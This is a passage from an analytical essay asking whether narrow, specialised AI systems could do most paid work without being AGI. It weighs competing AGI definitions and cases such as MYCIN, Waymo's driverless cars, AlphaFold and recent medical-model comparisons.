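A system with a perfect score on one ability and zero on the other nine would score 10 per cent overall. Most narrow systems would score lower, because each ability covers several skills. A pocket calculator could not earn even the 2 per cent for arithmetic, since the tests include word problems. An address reader might earn part of the 1 per cent for recognising letters and words. AlphaFold would probably score zero, because none of the tests involve the shapes of proteins. On this definition a narrow system cannot come close to being AGI, however commercially valuable it is.

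The total can also overstate a system's ability. A system could score 90 per cent with zero for long-term memory storage, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a kind of "amnesia" would severely limit it. They recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is a reason to look at the lowest score, and GPT-5's was zero.

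Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat having no memory as no worse than having no speed, even though a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds suggests unequal weights, based partly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people. But the illustrative weights give memory storage only 7 per cent, so a system that was perfect apart from its amnesia would score 93 per cent, higher than under equal weights, and GPT-5's total would rise to about 64 per cent. In any weighted sum, a missing ability lowers the score only by its own weight, however many other abilities depend on it. Reynolds also proposes retesting systems after a delay, without their notes, and reporting separately whether what they learned has lasted, which deals with this problem better.

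### Replacement AI

Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate economic category, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete. This is close to the meaning of "full replacement of labour" in the sufficiency argument.

Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from AI that replaces human workers because AGI in their sense does not guarantee replacement. Their tests cover what well-educated people can generally do but leave out physical tasks and specialised know-how, so a system could score 100 per cent without knowing how to fit a boiler or file a company's accounts. The tests also don't measure what a system costs to use. They call their subject "human-level AI" as opposed to "economy-level AI", and say that their score does not directly predict automation.

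People who define AGI by breadth and people who don't can both ask whether narrow systems could make human labour obsolete, because the question can be stated without the word "AGI".

### Usefulness without generality, and generality without usefulness

Here, a system is "general" if it has the breadth of an ordinary educated adult, and "useful" if somebody would pay at least what it costs to run. A system can be both, neither, or only one of the two.

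| | General | Not general |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful** | An assistant with an educated adult's breadth, at a tenth of a salary | A card-fraud detector |
| **Not useful** | The same assistant, at $3,000 for each query | A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses |

The fraud detector is narrow but worth paying for, while the $3,000 assistant is general but too expensive to use. The $3,000 figure comes from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that o3 did much better than earlier models on puzzles made of coloured grids, but that each puzzle cost about $30 in computing in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. o3 did not have an educated adult's breadth, and the cost of computing a given answer can fall quickly. But at $3,000 per query, an office that gave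 an assistant 20 queries a day would spend $60,000 a day, and it would hire a person instead.

A general system can still be too slow or too expensive. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compares that year's leading AI models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was general-purpose because people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, although today's computers are far faster and more reliable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the AI models were general in a similar way, with their flaws still to be fixed.

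Hendrycks and colleagues would not count a very slow system as AGI, because speed is one of their ten abilities and such a system could score at most 90 per cent. An extremely expensive system could still score 100 per cent.

The table shows that usefulness and generality are different properties, but neither the table nor definitions can establish how often they occur together. Most of the work that employers pay for may be like fraud detection, or fraud detection may be unusual and most work may need something like the assistant.

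### The case for defining AGI by work

The best argument for an economic definition is that it measures what most people want to know. A paralegal worried about redundancy needs to know whether a machine can do the job for less money, and a score for repeating rhythms doesn't help answer that. A finance ministry planning for a fall in income tax revenue needs to know the same thing.

The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* defends this approach against Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. Vallor considers general intelligence an outdated scientific idea that refers to nothing real, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Vallor thinks researchers can explain more by studying particular abilities. The post largely accepts this as a point about science, but argues that AGI still makes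 sense as a product, as a word processor does. No single scientific property is common to all word processing, but people know what a word processor is and can see how it changed secretarial work by comparing a 1960s office with a modern one. AGI would be a machine that does a much wider set of tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

Breadth definitions can survive Vallor's criticism too. Hendrycks and colleagues do not need to assume a single faculty called general intelligence, because they test ten abilities and add up the results.

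The post also argues that a package of this kind is plausible because many intellectual tasks "seem to come bundled together". This empirical claim could mean that employers buy the tasks together, or that a system that can do one can usually do the others. If it is true, any system that does most valuable work will in practice be broad, and the economic and cognitive definitions will pick out roughly the same systems. Otherwise, the Charter's definition might apply to a large set of narrow systems that nobody would call generally intelligent. This defence of the economic definition therefore works best if the sufficiency argument is wrong.

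### Economic value is not a cognitive property

Suppose that AI systems outperform people at work that makes up 52 per cent of the economy by value. Over the next few years, households spend more on live music and home care, which the systems do badly, and the figure falls to 48 per cent. On the Charter's definition, if "most" means most by value, AGI existed and then stopped existing, although the systems did not change. This seems wrong if AGI is supposed to be a kind of mind.

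A defender can answer that many useful words depend on facts outside the thing they describe. A novel stops being a bestseller when people stop buying it, even though its text is the same. "AGI" could likewise describe a system's place in the economy. That is a reasonable use, but people who adopt it should not then treat the arrival of AGI as a discovery about intelligence.

### The changing set of paid tasks

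A different objection is that nobody can say which work an economic definition covers. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, first tries to give the most defensible economic definition. AGI would be a system that can do a large majority, say 90 per cent, of economically important tasks, excluding those that involve handling physical things. The system would need no more than a simple prompt or a single example for each task, and it would compete with an average human professional on quality, speed and cost.

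Togelius then argues that even this version fails, because the economic importance of a task depends on the technology of the day. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and typesetters and spellcheckers had jobs until computers replaced them. People moved on to other work, much of which nobody had foreseen. Togelius says that the economic definition, taken literally, implies that "we have reached AGI several times in the history of civilization".

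That conclusion follows only if many separate inventions can count together as one AGI. Togelius's own version requires a machine that can do 90 per cent of the intellectual tasks of its day from a simple prompt, and no earlier period had one. A printing press, for example, cannot proofread.

Still, the underlying problem is real, and Togelius considers two solutions. One is to define the list of tasks as of a particular date, such as January 2025. Togelius is disappointed that this definition would be short-lived, since "AGI" would mean something else a year later. But statisticians face the same problem when measuring inflation. They price a fixed basket of goods and update it from time to time, and the results are useful as long as everyone knows which basket was used. A dated list of tasks would likewise be good enough for a forecast or a contract.

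The other repair is to include every task that becomes valuable after the system arrives. Togelius correctly objects that nobody could test this without waiting decades. It would also turn the economic definition into one based on breadth, because a system that can take on work nobody has yet thought of needs breadth of learning, not just a long list of existing skills.

### Whether a human standard can be general

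Goldfeder and colleagues criticize the breadth definitions. They argue that any definition that uses people as the standard is inconsistent, because it claims to be about generality but measures only what humans happen to be good at. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for this reason. They also reject the Charter's, because evaluators would have to test systems on an ever-growing set of tasks. Togelius makes much the same complaint.

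They also reject definitions that do aim at full generality, such as Legg and Hutter's, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform well in every possible environment. Their objections therefore rule out any definition, whether or not it limits its scope. This should count against their reading of "general" more than against the definitions, because on that reading the word could never apply to anything anyone could build.

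In ordinary use, "general" means broad within an understood range. A general practitioner treats a wide range of human illnesses but not animals, and a general store sells many kinds of goods but not every kind. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly set their range as the abilities of a well-educated adult, which is consistent with calling it general.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. They add that a human standard could lead researchers to imitate people instead of building systems to do important things that people cannot. This may be good advice about research, but the objection to calling narrow systems AGI requires only breadth, and their answer does not show that a system with an educated adult's breadth would lack it.

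### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In an early 2026 comment article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They hold that current large language models, the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots, are AGI by reasonable standards.

Chen and colleagues use "breadth" to mean ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, as Johnson explains in the university's account of the article. They also require depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or a body. On the last point, they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In their view,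 a machine should not have to meet a higher standard than an individual person does to count as generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judge that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that this is enough to count as AGI.

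GPT-5 scored only 57 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests a few months earlier. Part of the difference comes from what each group measures. GPT-5 did well on the abilities that maths olympiads and PhD problems draw on, but it scored zero on storing new memories, which the three tiers do not test directly. It is not obvious which group is using the term "general intelligence" correctly. Someone with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and few people would deny that they are generally intelligent, even though they would struggle to keep most jobs.

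The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because readers who know the Charter might take "AGI has arrived" to mean that machines now outperform people at most paid work. Chen and colleagues do not argue for that. They treat profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not as part of what it is.

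### Which part of the dispute is verbal

If two people agree about everything a set of AI systems can do, what each system costs and which workers it has replaced, but still disagree about whether any of the systems is AGI, they are disagreeing about a word. Much of the argument over AGI is like this. Aguilera Briones compares DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' score and Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. More evidence about what systems can do will not make these measures agree.

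Aguilera Briones also tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports the claim under a performance-based definition but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Judging it under an economic definition would require evidence that the systems are replacing labour.

A dispute over what "AGI" means can still have consequences. While the Microsoft clause was in force, a declaration of AGI could have changed who owned the rights to very valuable technology. A law that mentions AGI without defining it would cause similar trouble. Drafters can avoid this by writing down the test that matters or by choosing a date, as the two companies eventually did.

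The objection is correct about narrow systems taken one at a time. On every definition here except the profit threshold, a system that does one task is not AGI, however much it earns. But this doesn't weaken the sufficiency argument, which is about what work narrow systems can do, whether or not they count as AGI. For two people to disagree only about the word "AGI", they would have to agree on all the facts, including how much paid work narrow systems can do. Nobody has all those facts at present, and people who disagree about them are disagreeing about more than a definition.

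## Whether work can be specified in advance

The first premise of the sufficiency argument is that valuable work can be specified well enough in advance to build a system for it. The usual objection is that real work keeps producing cases that nobody listed. An accounts clerk who knows every rule for paying invoices may still receive one from a supplier whose owner died last week and whose two sons have each sent their own bank details. People deal with such cases by using what they know from outside the job or learning something new, and a narrow system can do little of either.

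Engineers met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs meant to hold the knowledge of a human specialist.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, a program that a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by its builders, describes the program's two main parts. The knowledge base held medical knowledge, mostly as rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C". The inference engine applied the rules.

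The engine mostly worked backwards from a goal. To find out whether C was true, it searched for a rule that concluded C, such as "if B, then C", and then for a rule that concluded B, such as "if A, then B". When it needed a fact that only the doctor could supply, such as a laboratory result, it displayed a question. The doctor typed single words or standard phrases in reply, and the program finally recommended a course of antibiotics.

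McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* that, within its domain, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases who had to work the same way it did. Yet nobody had put it into routine use.

McCarthy points out that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death, and it had no way to detect that this case was beyond its competence. When a doctor entered bacteria that MYCIN had no entry for, it printed "unrecognized response". This happened with the bacterium that causes Legionnaires'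 disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. That failure was safer because the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere.

McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. A doctor would know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea. So MYCIN might have been good enough to advise doctors, but its test scores were no evidence that it could replace a doctor.

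### Falling off the plateau

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) draws a more general lesson from programs like this, and much of the paper supports the first premise. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to start Dendral, an early expert system for chemistry. One Dendral problem was to find the structure of a molecule from its formula and laboratory data. Geometry alone left 42,867,912 candidates. As the builders added more kinds of chemical knowledge, the number fell to one.

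Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to become competent with 50 to 1,000 rules, and that the same number again would take it much of the way to full expertise. Nobody had to know all the rules at the start, because most of them came from experts correcting the program's mistakes as they appeared. "In advance" can therefore be a little misleading, since a specification can grow during testing.

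Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge, because the system failed abruptly outside what it knew. People are competent over a much wider range, and their performance declines more gradually beyond it, because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, try switching the device off and on, or reason by analogy with leaks in water pipes. A program for diagnosing skin diseases has no such general knowledge, and might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

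Their explanation, the Breadth Hypothesis, was that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They said they called it a hypothesis rather than a principle because the evidence for it was thinner than the evidence for the value of specialist knowledge.

An employer may not mind if a system meets one case a year that it cannot handle, as long as somebody notices, but needs an alternative if such cases come up every morning or go unnoticed.

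Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) expected broad knowledge to help with learning as well as with surprises. They thought people take in a new fact mostly by finding something similar they already know and noting the exceptions, so the more someone knows, the more they can learn. Four decades of work on Cyc did not produce general intelligence, but this is better evidence against entering common sense by hand than against the Breadth Hypothesis. Large language models have since learned much of the same knowledge from text, and have no trouble with the spotty car.

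Machine learning also changed what it takes to specify a task. MYCIN's builders had to state its rules, but people can now build an address reader from many examples of handwriting labeled with the right answers, without writing down what distinguishes a 1 from a 7. People's inability to list every case is therefore no longer a strong objection. The harder problem is that a system may fail on cases unlike its examples.

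### Robotaxis

Driving is a good test because nobody can list all the situations a driver will face, even though almost anyone can say what a driver should do. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla develops self-driving cars, argued in 2021 that general self-driving was hard because it required solving a large part of real-world AI. The strongest version of this claim is that nobody can automate driving without solving general intelligence. A driver may have to guess what a child with a ball will do next, read a handwritten detour sign, or work out whether a police officer is waving them on or telling them to stop.

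Alphabet's Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By early November, it had about 4,000 vehicles providing more than 500,000 trips a week, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra counts 14 cities, while Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15, with 15 more to follow in the United States.

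By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. It puts the reduction in crashes with any reported injury at 82 per cent. This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that Waymo must file with the federal regulator. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

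A system that can only drive has a much better injury record on these streets than human drivers do, which is strong evidence that driving as a whole does not require general intelligence.

However, the task that Waymo specified is smaller than driving in general. The cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. Waymo can also withdraw its cars from a type of road. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. A taxi driver who moves from Phoenix to a village in Norway has to learn some new signs and get used to ice, but can drive there without anyone mapping the roads first.

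Restricting where a system drives is fair. Employers restrict human jobs too, and a system that drives only in cities can be worth a lot of money. But Musk was talking about driving in general, and success in 15 mapped cities does not show that a narrow system could do all of it.

### Help from people and from general-purpose models

Waymo's cars also get help from people. Remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to data from California's regulator analysed by Hubbard. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. As Waymo described the service in 2024, a car in a confusing situation sends a question to a person, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round, while the software stays in control of the car.

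The regulator's figures show that the cars received help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so there was no sign over those few months that they were coming to need less of it. The figures do not show how unusual these situations were, or how many of the cars would have managed alone if they had waited. Waymo reportedly plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, and will need remote operators for them (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

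A rough calculation suggests that remote staff do only a small part of the work. The California total comes to about 1,760 requests a day, or about 59 hours of work if each request takes two minutes. The cars drove about 360,000 miles on an average day, which would take human drivers 24,000 hours at 15 miles an hour. The two minutes is a guess, and staff also have to be on duty when nothing is happening, but even ten times as much remote work would be small compared with the driving.

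This supports the claim that narrow systems are enough for most paid work. A specification doesn't have to cover every case if the system can detect that it is in difficulty, stop safely and pass the problem to a person. MYCIN could not do this with the cholera patient. It is easier for cars than for aircraft or surgical robots, because a car can usually stop fairly safely. To replace labour fully, though, AI would also have to do the work of the remote staff, however few they are. That work is likely to be the hardest part to specify, because it consists of the cases the software could not handle.

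Waymo's driving software may owe some of its ability to a general-purpose model. In December 2025 Waymo said it had used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to train a component that helps with rare and complicated scenes, such as a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. This combination of specialist skill for ordinary driving and broad knowledge for surprises is close to what Lenat and Feigenbaum recommended.

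Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, years before Gemini existed. A system that has absorbed some knowledge from a general-purpose model is also still narrow if all it can do is drive. But the 2020 service was much smaller, and it is unclear how much of the recent expansion or safety record depends on the newer component. If rare scenes require that component, narrow systems can do the driving only after someone has built a general one.

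### Rare failures

Rare cases matter so much in driving because people are already very reliable drivers. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about one every 4.8 million miles. A system that drove 99.999 per cent of its miles without a serious crash would still have one every 100,000 miles, nearly 50 times as often as people do.

Breadth does not guarantee this kind of reliability, and an average score can hide the lack of it. Two general-purpose models could each average 97 right answers on a test of 100 easy questions. The first fails on the same three questions every time. The second has a 3 per cent chance of failing on any question, whatever it did the time before. Over ten runs of the test, the first model will get 97 questions right every time, but the second will get only about 74 right every time. An employer can avoid giving the first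 model the questions it fails on, but can't do this with the second because it could fail on any of them.

Suppose an office handles 1,000 invoices a day with a system that processes 97 per cent of them correctly. A clerk can pick out the 30 bad ones in an hour if they look odd, but if they look like the others, the clerk has to check all 1,000 and most of the saving disappears. The problem is worse in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about two times in three.

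Cases that a job's specification leaves out are a reason to prefer a general system only if it handles them more reliably than a narrow one. The second International AI Safety Report notes that leading general-purpose models still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. An employer would therefore have to test, for each job, whether the general system is more reliable.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

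Sometimes the whole task is new, rather than just an odd case within a familiar one, because an employer reorganises the work or the set of paid tasks changes. MYCIN was also poorly suited to new tasks. McCarthy notes that it never compared the infections of two patients, so modifying it to learn from experience would have been hard.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Deep Blue, for example, played superb chess, but its play revealed little about what else it could learn.

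Leaving out the weights and averages over many tasks, the central ratio is:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the situations the system has trained on. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets while learning. Efficiency is difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at assessing mortgage applications, with a difficulty of 60 units, and both start with 20 units of priors. One needs 580 units of experience and the other needs 100. Their efficiencies are 60/600, or 0.1, and 60/120, or 0.5, so the second system is five times as efficient, although both do the job equally well.

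Chollet's measure gives a system less credit for learning a task if it started with a lot of prior knowledge or training. An employer would use a somewhat different measure. A mortgage lender, for example, would welcome that head start if someone else had paid for it, and would care about how much more instruction the system needs before it can do the new task. A general-purpose model that can learn the lender's procedures from one manual may be very useful, even if it first had to train on much of the internet.

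### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues advocate specialised AI but put learning at the centre of their proposal. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

They measure how quickly a system learns new skills rather than using a checklist of skills, which would never be complete. But speed is not enough by itself. A program that could learn any new board game in a second but nothing else would still be narrow. The requirement that SAI can learn "any task humans can do" is a requirement of breadth, and it rules out this program.

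This seems to reintroduce a requirement for generality. SAI could start with few skills, but it would have to be able to learn a wider range of them than any person ever could, since nobody can learn to do every human job well, let alone better than everyone else.

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but they object to calling it general because a definition limited to important tasks covers only a subset of all possible tasks. They also reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They do not expect SAI to be one model that does everything, because they think fast adaptation needs a variety of models and specialised modules. For example, they write that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

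The point about subsets is mainly about the word "general". In the ordinary sense, a system that could learn any human job would be extremely general. Goldfeder and colleagues nearly concede the underlying point when they say that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires being able to learn "generic knowledge". They want systems to get this knowledge through self-supervised learning, which uses the structure of unlabelled data. Lenat wanted systems to have such knowledge for a similar reason, though he wanted people to type it in.

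The point about separate models is more substantial. A broad learning process could produce one narrow system for proteins and another for laundry, and customers would need only the finished systems. The first premise could then be true of the systems that employers buy, even if developers needed something much more general to make them.

Whether this is enough depends on where the learning has to happen. When Waymo improves its software to deal with burning vehicles, it can install the update in thousands of cars, and no car has to learn anything by itself. Much of what workers learn is too local for that. In one week the bookkeeper of a small charity might find out that a donor hates getting letters, that the treasurer reads accounts only on paper, and that the man who rents the hall pays reliably but late. No developer is going to release an update containing these facts. A system that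 took over the bookkeeper's job would have to learn them at work, as Nilsson's "educable" systems were supposed to do, or somebody at the charity would have to keep supplying them.

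## Whether specialised systems perform better than general ones

The second premise of the sufficiency argument is that a system built for one task does it at least as well as a general-purpose model. This could be false even for tasks that an employer can specify completely.

The usual reason for believing that specialised systems perform better is that resources are limited. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that an animal with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. Similarly, they expect an AI system that uses all its capacity and computing on one task to do better at that task than a system that also has to cover unrelated ones.

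A specialised system has an advantage over a general one with the same budget because it can spend the whole budget on one task, but budgets are rarely equal. The developer of a general-purpose model can spend far more because many kinds of customers share the cost, and some of what the model learns for one customer's task may help with another's. So the specialised system could still perform worse on its one task.

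### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, which is about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. Wolpert had already proved a version about learning from examples, which is more relevant here.

Take a finite set of cases and consider every possible way of labelling them. Train a learner on some of the cases, and count its accuracy only on the others. Then for any two learners A and B,

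Σ accuracy(A, f) = Σ accuracy(B, f)

where the sum runs over every possible labelling f. If all labellings are equally likely, no learner is better than any other on cases it has not seen.

For example, suppose an office receives three invoices, each either fine (0) or faulty (1). Two learners are told whether each of the first two is faulty, and must guess the third. The "copier" guesses that the third will be like the second, and the "contrarian" guesses the opposite.

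| The three invoices | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. Any other rule would do equally well, because whatever the first two invoices are, the third is fine in one row and faulty in another.

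"Averaging over all problems" gives those eight rows equal weight, but in a real office some rows are much more likely than others. If all three invoices come from one supplier, whose billing software either works or doesn't, nearly every case will fall in the first row or the last, and the copier will nearly always win. When there are many cases, nearly all the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern, and nobody pays to have them solved.

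The theorem does not favour specialists either, because on average over all problems they perform the same as every other method. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly infer that a learner does well only when its assumptions suit its problems, but the same assumptions can suit a great many problems. For example, the assumption that the next case will probably resemble recent ones is useful for invoices, patients' temperatures and tomorrow's weather. The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but no employer needs such a method.

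### Negative and positive transfer

A more practical argument for specialised systems is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another. Training reduces a neural network's errors by gradually adjusting numbers called parameters. When two tasks share parameters, training on one may raise a parameter that training on the other lowers, and the network can end up with a compromise that suits neither task. The opposite effect, in which training on one task improves performance on another, is called positive transfer.

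A small calculation shows when to expect each. Two clinics want to estimate how long their average appointment lasts. Each has only a few records, so an estimate from its own records has an expected squared error of 1. If the clinics pool their records and share one estimate, their chance errors partly cancel and that part of the error falls to 1/2. But if their true averages differ by d minutes, the shared estimate will be off by d/2 for each clinic, so the total is

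1/2 + d²/4

Pooling helps both clinics when the difference is one minute, which gives an error of 0.75, but hurts both when it is three minutes, which gives an error of 2.75. The break-even difference is about 1.4 minutes, and it shrinks as the clinics collect more records because there is then less chance error for pooling to cancel.

Specialising therefore makes most sense for a task that has plenty of its own data and differs a lot from other tasks. A bigger model can avoid the compromise by learning which clinic each record came from and keeping a separate estimate for each clinic, so negative transfer is a bigger problem for small models.

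*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which introduces a very large model for science, describes a possible case of positive transfer. It compares the model with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model trained on the same biological information in less fluent wording. The broad model scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on a test about protein fluorescence, and 72.70 to 19.79 on a test about enzyme functions. However, the broad model was also larger, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of breadth and size. The specialist's score of 2.57 also suggests that it was a weak baseline.

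### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in people's knowledge of a subject. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. People sometimes take this as a reason to expect general systems to overtake specialised ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but deny that it counts against specialisation. They say that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that a system can be narrow while containing very little human knowledge of its task. It became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from,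 and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

So the bitter lesson doesn't refute the second premise. But the reply doesn't establish the premise either, because it assumes that the extra computing is best spent on proteins alone. If training on chemistry papers also improved the predictions, training only on proteins would be a disadvantage.

Other defenders of specialists disagree with the lesson more directly. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose writing down the structure of each field, for example as a map of how its concepts relate, and using it to generate training material for small models. They expect societies of these models to outperform one giant model. One of their examples is AlphaGeometry, which solved olympiad geometry problems by combining a learned model with a formal language and a deduction engine made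 for geometry. General-purpose models have since caught up at olympiad mathematics.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the standard example of a successful specialised system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

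Goldfeder and colleagues attribute AlphaFold's success in the contest to its task-specific training and network design. But its rivals were also specialised systems, and no general-purpose model of the time could have made a serious attempt. The result therefore shows how good a specialised system can be, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold was better than a general one.

Protein-structure systems have since become broader. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces some of its predecessor's protein-specific machinery with a more generic method that generates atom positions directly. It was more accurate than many tools built for only one of these types of interaction. Boltz-2, released by another group in 2025, also estimates how strongly a potential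 drug will bind to its target. These systems are still narrow because they only model molecules, but even in this field the most specialised system has not been the best.

### Medicine: two studies with opposite results

Research on medical language models has changed direction more than once. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical text clearly outperformed much larger general models given only instructions and a few examples. Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) showed that GPT-4 could excel at medical exams with well-designed prompts and no medical training. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete.

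In June 2026, two studies that tested OpenEvidence reached opposite conclusions. OpenEvidence is a language model trained on medical literature, and about 40 per cent of physicians use it, according to the company.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They compared two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Three AI models judged the systems' answers to 500 questions from two public benchmarks. For another 100 questions, based on real queries from physicians, the judges were a panel of 12 physicians who did not know which system had written each answer. The general-purpose models did better than the specialised products on all three sets of questions.

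The makers of both specialised products objected. They said that general-purpose models may have been trained on the benchmark answers, as peer reviewers had also pointed out, and that the physicians' questions were few and mostly unpublished. OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its system to build what the company called a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as required.

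The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. The general models were newer than those in the first study: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search.

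Feng and colleagues scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won, counting ties as neither. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Its largest lead was on sources, at +38.8.

This study has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, though under a plan agreed with outside researchers. Only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The study also used little of the careful prompting that can improve general-purpose models' answers.

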